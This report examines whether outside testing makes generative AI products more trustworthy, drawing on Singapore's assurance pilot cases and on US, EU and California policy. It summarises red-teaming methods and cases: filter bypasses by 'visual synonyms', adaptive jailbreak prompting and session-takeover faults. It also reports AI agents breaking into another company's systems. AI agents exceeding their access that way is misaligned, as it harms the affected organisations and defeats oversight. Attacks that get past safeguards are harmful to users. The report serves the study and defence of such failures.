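# Does Third-Party Testing Make Generative AI Products More Trustworthy?

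## What third-party testing is and what it would have to change

Third-party testing of generative AI is testing by an organisation that neither built the product nor offers it to users. Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or other content on request. Most of the text systems run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of writing to predict what comes next. Hospitals, banks and airports have begun to use such systems in daily work, and some of them pay or invite outsiders to test what they have built. They hope the testing will improve the product and lead users to trust it. The question is whether the product deserves more reliance after the test than before, and whether the test was the reason.

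Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, has an application that summarises colonoscopy reports. It reads two free-text reports, one on the examination and one from the laboratory that studied the tissue. It then picks out eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel), and drafts a summary with a recommendation for follow-up in line with American guidelines. AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit body under Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested the application during the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions with outside testers. SoftServe compared the application's facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports with answers that the hospital's staff and medical experts had prepared. The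 exercise took the two teams around 30 hours.

### The model and the application

The summariser uses a fine-tuned version of Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose. The application is the finished product, which combines this model with the platform staff use to reach it, the written instructions that accompany every report, the format of the summary and any checks on the summary. Here Anthropic is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

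Outside tests of models have focused on safety. Testers ask whether a model could help an attacker break into computers or make a biological weapon, or whether it acts in ways its developer did not intend. A model can do well on these tests and still be part of an unreliable product. The summariser could harm a patient by missing a single polyp, even if it had no dangerous capabilities. SoftServe's comparison suggested that the software extracted facts significantly more accurately one at a time than when a single prompt asked for all eight. That fix is in the hospital's own design, and a safety test of Claude alone would not have revealed it.

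In its main report on the pilot, AI Verify Foundation (2025) gave two reasons why applications need their own tests. The first is that the acceptable error rate depends on the use, since an invented fact that is a nuisance in a staff helpdesk can be dangerous in a clinic. The second is that every database, business process and older computer system a deployer connects to the model adds a place where something can go wrong.

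Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, that an audit of a firm building on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. Model tests can help many products at once, since one improvement to a model can benefit every product that uses it, but they show little about any single product. An application test shows more about one product on one set of documents, but its result is hard to generalize. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

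### Who does the testing

Most of the testing that developers report is in-house, done by the company's own staff. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and classifies 68% of them as internal. In-house testers usually have the best access, but they work for an organisation that wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

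In other cases, a company asks an outside firm to run a test, as the hospital did with SoftServe. For general models, a prominent example is METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond some free use of their products and computing power. So a company that "commissions" a test may pay for it, or may only invite it, supply the access and negotiate the terms.

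Government institutes also test AI products, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI works with both under voluntary agreements, so the institutes need its consent for early or privileged access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security faults in the company's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. They showed that an attacker could combine the faults with another technique to take over a user's session.

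Academics, security researchers and ordinary users also test products through the public version, without the company's permission or help. METR does this as well as testing by invitation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations, labeling its June 2025 tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement" and its test of OpenAI's GPT-5 two months later "Partnership."

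People in the industry use "third-party" for all the testing covered here except in-house testing. The term means only that the tester and the company are separate organisations. It doesn't specify who chose the tester, who paid, what the tester could see or who had the final say over the report. METR (2026) called its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an independent external evaluation, and disclosed in the same post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "third party" in its title and "independent" in the line beneath, without indicating that a third-party evaluation might not be independent.

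Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, distinguishes outside professionals under contract to the developer or deployer from independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use a stricter definition, under which an independent evaluator can choose methods, interpret results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. It must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over the years. Even a state can find this standard hard to meet. In a joint exercise by government institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

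A few arrangements fit none of these descriptions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, so each tester was both an outsider and a competitor. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a plan in which the US government institute would help design tests, a private company would run them, and the developer would decide whether the government saw the results. Even SoftServe's test of the summariser, an ordinary commission, depended on the client hospital to prepare the answer key.

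Outside testing became a visible part of product launches when OpenAI invited experts to probe its image generator DALL-E 2 before its release in 2022, and then more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. One of the GPT-4 testers was ARC Evals, started in 2022 by the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes. It became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023, TIME reported. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the British institute had been building its testing team since November 2023. The United States set up a counterpart, and a network of such institutes soon linked ten countries. Accidents then prompted further commitments. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI then admitted to similar episodes. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary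 accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its internal models, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics found the terms narrower than the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. No law yet requires a developer to accept outside evaluation, according to NPR, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

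### Trustworthiness and trust

Trustworthiness is how much people should rely on a product for a stated use, whereas trust is how much they do rely on it. A summariser might be trustworthy enough to produce a first draft that a doctor compares with the original reports, but not trustworthy enough for the doctor to skip reading them. Changi General Hospital wanted to use its application on a large scale without a person verifying every summary, which requires much more of the software.

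Trust in a product and its trustworthiness can move in opposite directions. SoftServe found that the summariser sometimes gave the same recommendation as the experts even though it had extracted a fact wrongly. The likely reason, according to AI Verify Foundation, is that several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so a mistake in one may make no difference. A doctor who looked only at the final recommendations would see one correct answer after another and might stop opening the original reports. If the hospital then extended the product to a clinic whose staff use unfamiliar abbreviations, and the extraction errors multiplied, the product would be less trustworthy even though she trusted it more. If the hospital instead repaired the extraction and told its doctors frankly what had been wrong, the product would be better, but some of them would stop using it.

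Both stories are invented, though the mismatch between facts and recommendations is real. They show why a rise in confidence is a poor measure of whether an outside test did any good. According to Dias, testing should make sure that people trust AI only where trust is warranted, and build justified trust where it is missing. On that view, a sound test of a bad product should lower trust in it.

### Four links

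For an outside test to improve a product, and for the public to know it, four things have to happen in turn.

1. The tester finds a fault that the company did not know about, or knew about and would not have acted on.
2. The company fixes the fault.
3. The fix lasts through later versions of the product.
4. People outside the company get an accurate picture of the product.

Under the first link, an outside test adds value only if it leads to improvements that would otherwise have come later or not at all. A tester who reports ten faults already on the company's repair list adds little, however thorough the work. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent seems to have added value, since OpenAI itself calls the faults it found novel. The Changi case is less clear. The hospital already doubted the automatic score it had been using to check its summaries, which was one reason it joined the pilot, so it might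 have found the weaknesses alone, only more slowly. Testers can also miss faults for lack of time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. A voluntary standard for evaluators describes 20 or more business days as often necessary.

A reported fault may then go unrepaired. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the tests behind them are rigorous and feed into actual decisions. The largest count so far, Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), covers 449 evaluation reports on leading models. It identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and tied to the finding. The 86% may include faults that companies repaired without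 saying so, and an outsider usually cannot tell these from faults left unrepaired. Some reports may never reach the people who could act on them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that many of the researchers it consulted did not know which channels existed or which one applied.

Fixes can also stop working as developers replace models, deployers rewrite instructions, and users change what they ask for. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds. Keeping test results current takes a lot of work even for a small product like Changi's. The hospital's platform had no built-in way to run SoftServe's checks, so repeating them routinely would have meant either substantial integration work or extra steps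 for staff on each report. Every change to the instructions would also require new answers from busy medical experts, and SoftServe's 100 or so reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones.

The first three links, finding a problem, fixing it and keeping it fixed, concern the product. The fourth is what patients, buyers and regulators come to believe about the product, and it can fail even when the other three succeed. The results of the Changi test are confidential to the hospital and SoftServe, and the foundation that ran the pilot did not ask to see them. Another hospital considering a similar tool can learn from the case study how to test it, down to the order of the steps, but not how often Changi's tool was wrong or whether Changi later changed it.

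## Why organisations commission outside tests

An organisation may commission an outside test to find faults, check its own results, bring in expertise, satisfy a regulator or reassure its customers. These aims call for different kinds of test, so a test that serves one well can be useless for another.

### What developers want

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

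In confirmation, outsiders examine the developer's own testing. They may rerun its tests, judge whether the tests measure the right thing, or check whether the results justify the developer's conclusions. OpenAI sought this kind of review when it launched gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. To find out whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, OpenAI tried to do so itself. Few organisations outside the big AI companies could have repeated this experiment, and OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the reviewers' advice changed the final procedure. The company also published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can see part of what the review added.

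Robustness means testing the same claims by different methods, which the outside testers choose. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave early versions to several organisations. METR measured how long a task the model could complete, and SecureBio ran its own virology test. The Forum also counts deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards as tests of robustness.

Developers may commission outside tests to fill gaps in their own knowledge or staff. For example, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

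Ahmad and colleagues give four goals for external red teaming. Outsiders can find new risks. For example, testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. Outsiders can also stress-test safeguards. Testers of DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Outsiders can bring specialist knowledge, as the scientists did with o1. Finally, they can assess a system independently, which OpenAI hopes will make the results more credible by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

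In November 2025, OpenAI sorted its work with outside assessors into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. These correspond closely to the Forum's categories of robustness, confirmation and supplementation. In the probing, experts tried their own biological scenarios on a model that would answer any request, and scored how much it would help an expert and a novice.

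The 2025 list has no category for finding new risks. OpenAI defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety, and even the open-ended ones address a particular capability. OpenAI still does red teaming to look for unexpected problems, but treats it as a separate activity. A third-party assessment therefore doesn't imply that anyone searched for dangers outside the chosen subjects. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores measure only written promises, and a company may do more than it promises.

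After its agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI again gave discovery as a reason for outside testing. It said that giving four outside organisations deep access would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", ITPro reported. In the same announcement, OpenAI also mentioned informing the public and keeping its promise to the White House, so one arrangement has to serve all three purposes.

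### What deployers want

A deployer usually wants to know only whether the product is reliable in one use, as Changi General Hospital did with its summariser. Of all the aims of outside testing, this is the closest to trustworthiness.

A deployer may also need to show that it obeys the law. AB 1405, one of California's new laws on AI auditors, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An audit can also help a company limit its legal liability if its AI causes harm. A company that buys an audit for this reason needs evidence that it took care, whether or not the audit improves the product.

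Other deployers want to reassure clients and boards. A firm that sells a customer-service chatbot to banks, for example, may want a report to show to the banks' purchasing departments, or to its own directors before launch. Such readers may lack the time or expertise to judge the test itself, so they look mainly at the conclusion.

### Where the aims conflict

Suppose a tester finds thirty faults in a firm's chatbot. The test was money well spent if the firm wanted to find faults, but the report is an embarrassment if it wanted something to show banks. If the tester had found nothing, the sales staff would be pleased, but the engineers would not know whether the chatbot was sound or the test was weak.

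Testers therefore have an incentive to find many faults when a firm wants discovery, and few when it wants reassurance. A firm that wants to find faults should choose an aggressive tester, open up its systems and allow plenty of time, but one that wants a clean report has reason to do the opposite. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

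The conflict eases if the firm has time to repair the faults and test again. DALL-E's testers got round its defences, and OpenAI could then release a better-defended product. A report that describes the faults, the repairs and the second test can be useful to engineers and customers if the firm is willing to publish unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

Each aim has its own evidence of success, and a result that looks like success but proves little:

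| Aim | Evidence of success | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new risks | The tester reports a fault that the company did not know about, and the company can reproduce it | A long list of known faults, or an empty list |
| Confirming in-house results | An outsider reruns the tests that matter most to the decision and reports whether the results match | A reviewer reads a summary and finds it reasonable |
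| Testing robustness | Different methods lead to the same conclusion, or old attacks and new variants fail after a repair | The outsider reuses the developer's questions |
| Adding expertise | A specialist changes a test, a score or a decision | The system card mentions that specialists took part |
| Reliability in one use | On typical cases, the error rate stays below a limit that the deployer set beforehand | A high score on a general test |
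| Compliance | The auditor matches each legal duty to evidence that the company meets it | A certificate that lists no duties |
| Reassurance | Clients rely on the product where it works and hold back where it does not | Sales rise |

The term "confirmation" is slightly misleading, because a check that contradicts the developer serves the aim as well as one that agrees. Either result is hard to get. The Frontier Model Forum points out that rerunning a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the procedure, including the exact prompts. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so the developer and the tester need to agree in advance how large a difference counts as a disagreement. Reviewing a method takes fewer resources, but a reviewer who only reads about a test cannot catch mistakes in how staff ran it. OpenAI reduced this problem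 with gpt-oss by giving reviewers records of the test runs as well as a description of the method.

### Why many deployers do not commission tests

Many deployers never commission an outside test. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt says there is little demand for external assurance, which means having outsiders test, audit and certify a product so that others can rely on it. Pratt works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its research in 2026 traced the low demand to unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what outside assurers can offer, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of new systems.

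These obstacles need different remedies. Clearer rules would help a bank that does not know what its regulator expects and so cannot tell whether a test will be enough. A company that has never seen a useful test report may need an example more than a rule. The fear of exposure is harder to remove, because a tester who sees the prompts, data and code can find more problems than one who sees only the public product, but can also leak more.

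Some companies doubt that they need outside tests. BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued in a letter about one of the California bills that impact assessments and risk management programmes can make companies act responsibly without the concerns that third-party audits raise. Better information about testing would not persuade a deployer who agrees with BSA to commission an outside test.

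Organisations that buy assurance mostly buy it before launch. Assurers told Pratt and colleagues that clients request post-deployment monitoring less than any other service, although fixes can stop working after launch.

Partnership on AI and the UK's National Physical Laboratory polled attendees at a workshop during the AI Standards Hub Global Summit in Glasgow, and 52% named low demand for assurance as one of the biggest gaps in the field. When asked about the most promising ways to raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents, a difference of about four people. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for tested systems. The respondents included assurance specialists, who would gain from higher demand, and the organisers did not sample deployers who had decided against testing, so the poll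 is better evidence of what the assurance industry wants than of what would persuade deployers to commission tests.

### Pledges and legal duties

Governments have begun to press developers to use outside testers, but news reports sometimes present encouragement as law. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* uses the words "mandates" and "required" in describing the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord carries no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026)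 adds that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

The accord also combines two of the aims that can conflict. The outside auditor's task is confirmation, since it has to assess whether the company's own controls work as intended. But the signatories also wrote that the controls and audits will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and an honest audit might reduce that confidence. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. For the board review of their compliance, they agreed only to "aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

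In the European Union, the AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must follow the code's terms as well as the Act's. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

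Two new California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not oblige any company to hire an auditor, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that they do. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), SB 813 gives the main duties to a state agency, which must act by 2028 on how to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029 and forbids them to evaluate their own earlier work. Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to BSA, amendments in August made it clear that no developer or deployer has to engage a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary.

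Another Californian law, SB 1119, does require independent child safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots (programs that people talk to for company), according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The requirement covers the finished products but not the underlying models.

California's main law for AI developers is SB 53 of 2025, which requires large companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to require external evaluators as well, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An official report responded in November by recommending independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading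 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), uses the phrase "Mandatory ongoing third-party oversight", but only the legislature can make the recommendations law.

Campaigners want Congress to go further than the accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in urging the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The FRONTIER Act, the leading proposal in the House of Representatives, would scale audits to a company's size and let the government license independent assessors (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). It was still in committee in September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

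The most detailed account of the bill's tiers comes from an opinion newsletter, amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would undergo yearly audits of whether they follow their own published frameworks. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to retain licensed verifiers, who would judge whether the framework itself was adequate. The yearly audits may reveal little about safety, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 frameworks they studied a median score of 18%, and found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Saxena reports that companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties under the bill. It would therefore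 probably do little to create the demand for testing that Partnership on AI found missing among deployers.

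## How an outside firm tests a finished application

SoftServe's test of the colonoscopy summariser was one of 17 in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025 and involved 16 testing firms. The other products included a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients, a road safety chatbot and a scam checker. Of the 17 products, nine were in full use, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Five served customers or the public. The organisers required each outside firm to test the whole application, so a test of the underlying model or a review of the company's procedures did not qualify.

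The AI Verify Foundation divides the design of such a test into four choices: which risks to look for, how to measure them, what inputs to give the application, and who or what judges the output.

### The four choices

Each deployer listed the risks that mattered most to it, and the deployer and its tester tested some of them in the time available. Fifteen of the 17 pairs tested for inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers. Nine tested whether the product broke rules specific to its use, such as limits on investment advice, and nine tested for harmful or offensive content. The specific risks depended on the product. Checkmate, which runs the scam checker, feared that criminals would manipulate the tool into calling a fraudulent message authentic. Fourtitude, whose chatbot answers customers of Malaysian utilities and public bodies, feared causing religious, cultural or racial offence.

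Some pairs began with a general list of AI risks and rated each one for the product. Others, including Changi Airport and its testers, began by asking what would matter most to the deployer and the people affected. Starting with the deployer's concerns is often faster, according to AI Verify Foundation, but the deployer may have to justify its choices later. In both approaches the deployer had the main say over what to test, so the testers had less room to look for risks it had not considered.

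The testers next choose a metric, a way to express the risk as a number. For a tool that screens job candidates, they compared its results across sexes and races. For the bank's email tool, they measured how often a draft invented or contradicted facts, and how similar the drafts were when the input stayed the same. Standard metrics can mislead. "Faithfulness", for example, may mean that the source supports an answer or only that the source does not contradict it. If an airport's records say only that Terminal 3 has a pharmacy, and the chatbot tells a traveller that the pharmacy is open all night, the answer is faithful only under the second definition. Some summary scores also give every fact equal weight. A colonoscopy summary with seven of eight facts right would score 88%, even if the wrong fact was the number of polyps.

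Test data caused the most trouble, and 13 of the 17 pairs reported difficulty finding or making it. Only five used benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with fixed answers or scoring rules, because no general benchmark covers a company's own documents. Nine used data specific to the product, seven used red teaming, and ten simulated unusual but innocent situations. Many had few past records and made up realistic cases instead. Verify AI, which tested the road safety chatbot, had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot relies on. These questions test whether the chatbot can find what is in the document, but drivers may phrase their questions in ways the document's wording doesn't suggest.

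Finally, the tester chooses how to judge the application's output. Human experts are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive. Fixed rules are cheap and transparent when an answer is simply right or wrong. For tone, completeness or offensiveness, most testers used a language model to score the output. AI Verify Foundation counts 14 testers that did this and 13 that used human reviewers, although its table reverses the two totals. On either count, at least ten of the 17 tests used both.

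### The hospital summariser

The hospital's existing automatic score measured the quality of a summary, but SoftServe also wanted to find out where a summary went wrong. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the procedure. The hospital's team changed the instructions slightly so that the software listed its eight facts in a fixed format that a program could read, and SoftServe put the experts' answers into the same format. SoftServe also wrote the American follow-up guidelines as a short program that takes in the facts and returns the matching recommendation.

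SoftServe could then compare the software's facts with the experts' facts, and the software's recommendation with the experts' recommendation. It could also check whether the software's recommendation followed from the software's own facts. Another check looked for contradictions within the facts, such as a size for the largest adenoma in a report that found none. (An adenoma is a benign growth that can become cancerous.)

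To see why the extra checks help, suppose a patient's reports describe two small adenomas with no worrying features. The guidelines recommend another colonoscopy in seven to ten years for one or two such adenomas, and in three to five years for three or four.

| Adenomas counted by the software | Its recommendation | Facts match the experts' | Recommendation matches the experts' | Recommendation follows from its own facts | Likely fault |
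|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7–10 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| 3 | 3–5 years | No | No | Yes | Reading the report |
| 2 | 3–5 years | Yes | No | No | Applying the guidelines |
| 3 | 7–10 years | No | Yes | No | Both, and the errors cancel out |

Testing only the final recommendation would pass the software in the last row. It would also fail to distinguish between the problems in the two middle rows, which need different repairs. If the software misreads reports, the hospital might give it more examples of medical abbreviations. If it misapplies the guidelines, the hospital could use an ordinary program like SoftServe's for that step.

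The comparison had weaknesses. AI Verify Foundation notes that SoftServe used a language model to extract facts as part of the evaluation, and the pair never ran a planned check that the experts' answers were consistent with one another. Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore have been errors in the answer key. SoftServe's program also left out some rare cases in the guidelines. The hospital had altered the instructions for the test, so the version SoftServe tested differed slightly from the one doctors would use.

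The exercise also produced suggestions for the product. If the software attached a confidence score to each fact, the hospital could have a person check only the doubtful reports. If it quoted the source text for each fact, a doctor could check a polyp's size in seconds. Both changes would reduce the work of checking summaries, provided the confidence scores were reliable.

### The airport chatbot

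A public chatbot has no fixed set of inputs, and a question often has no single correct answer. Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. It filters each question, looks up the airport's own information, has a language model write a reply, and checks the reply before sending it. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested the chatbot, one by imitating ordinary travellers and the other by imitating attackers.

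Guardrails AI generated about 100 multi-turn conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base, the documents the chatbot uses to answer questions. The conversations included both everyday and unusual requests. Three automated judges checked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. When patterns began to recur, the firm changed its priorities, which would have been harder with a fixed list of questions. But because it used the knowledge base both to write the conversations and to check the answers, a mistake in the airport's records would probably have gone unnoticed.

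PRISM Eval, from Paris, used a program that writes hostile prompts and uses the replies to refine its next attempts. It sent about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activity and manipulation. A language model scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (full compliance with detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The test did not measure factual accuracy.

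The attack results were hard to interpret. PRISM Eval reports the average number of steps needed to get a harmful answer, but there is no accepted minimum for a public chatbot. Without one, the firm compared AskMax with language models that lack its filters and document search, and the airport relied on its own expectations of quality. The test could therefore rank categories by weakness and help decide where to strengthen the chatbot, but it could not show that the chatbot was safe enough.

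### Using a model as judge

A tester can use a language model as a judge by giving it the question, the application's answer and a written criterion, often with a correct answer or source document for comparison. Asking for one overall mark leaves a lot to the model's discretion, so many testers ask for a series of smaller decisions instead.

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* sets out such a method for Singapore Airlines' website assistant, which the firm tested separately from the pilot. A language model splits both the assistant's answer and the correct answer into single claims. "You need a visa and six months left on your passport" becomes two claims. A judge model then checks how many of the assistant's claims appear in the correct answer, which gives the precision, and how many of the correct answer's claims appear in the assistant's, which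 gives the recall. Suppose the correct answer contains four claims and the assistant makes five, of which three match. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Because a low score does not show where the problem is, Resaro also measured whether the assistant had found the right documents and whether its claims came from them. If the search step found the wrong page, rewriting the instructions for the language model would not help much.

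The outside test used 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were variations, such as misspellings, on questions from the airline's in-house tests. The airline had already fixed the faults it found in-house, so the outside test could show what those tests had missed. Resaro published the method without the scores, so readers cannot tell how much the outside test added.

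Testers calibrate a judge against people before relying on it. In a guest piece for the pilot's report, Shahul E.S. of the evaluation company Ragas advises teams to pick one to three qualities that matter and decide whether to assess each with a pass or fail, a number or a ranking. Experts then score a sample of answers and give their reasons, which the team can use to improve the judge's instructions. At the airport, Guardrails AI compared judgements and adjusted the instructions three or four times, and staff then reviewed a sample spread across the topics.

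A judge can agree with the experts on most answers and still be useless. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches no errors. The calibration sample therefore needs enough wrong answers, and the tester has to count missed errors separately from false alarms.

Judges make mistakes for several other reasons. Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC warns in the same report that the scores depend heavily on how the instructions are worded and that the model's reasoning is hard to audit. A judge from the same family of models as the application might also favour its answers, although Bates had not seen this in PwC's own assessments. The answer key may also be wrong. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a test of a legal search tool in which small changes to how a question was framed could change the correct answer,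 so a judge comparing a reply with the old answer would mark a correct reply as wrong.

When language models both write and score test cases, one badly worded instruction can spoil thousands of results. The testing firm AIDX faced this risk when it tested a JobStreet feature that tells job seekers how well they fit a vacancy. It used one model to invent candidates and another to score replies from 1 to 5. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, AIDX checked samples by hand to catch such mistakes before they spread.

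Test results can be scored correctly and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Vulcan, a security firm, attacked a Thai banking group's staff assistant with 1,276 cases, covering 11 threats and 29 attack techniques in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* explains that this was because the assistant did not understand the text well enough to comply, not because it was better protected. Only a person who read the replies could tell these failures apart from proper refusals.

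### Whether the products improved

The pilot's organisers studied how deployers saw their risks and how testers designed and ran the tests, but not the results. The pilot is therefore good evidence on how to test an application, but gives almost no evidence on whether testing improved the 17 products. PRISM Eval planned a baseline test, a round of improvements and a follow-up test for the airport. This could have shown whether testing improved one product, but the published case study has no figures from any of these stages.

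The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Tests last up to three months and end in a published case study. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) states that results stay confidential to the deployer and tester unless one of them asks to share them with a regulator, and that participants should not expect certification.

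AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the scheme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies by mid-2026. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026, so the total includes the pilot. The newer cases include more agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. One agent works with accountants to classify and reconcile invoices, receipts and bank records (AI Verify Foundation, *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*).

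In two of the 2026 case studies, the Singaporean consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an application before and after repairs. AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes a chatbot that gives managers at the property company City Developments Limited figures on homes, offices, hotels and finance. Each user is allowed to see only some of these areas. Knovel logged in with seven accounts and tried to reach data in four areas from each.

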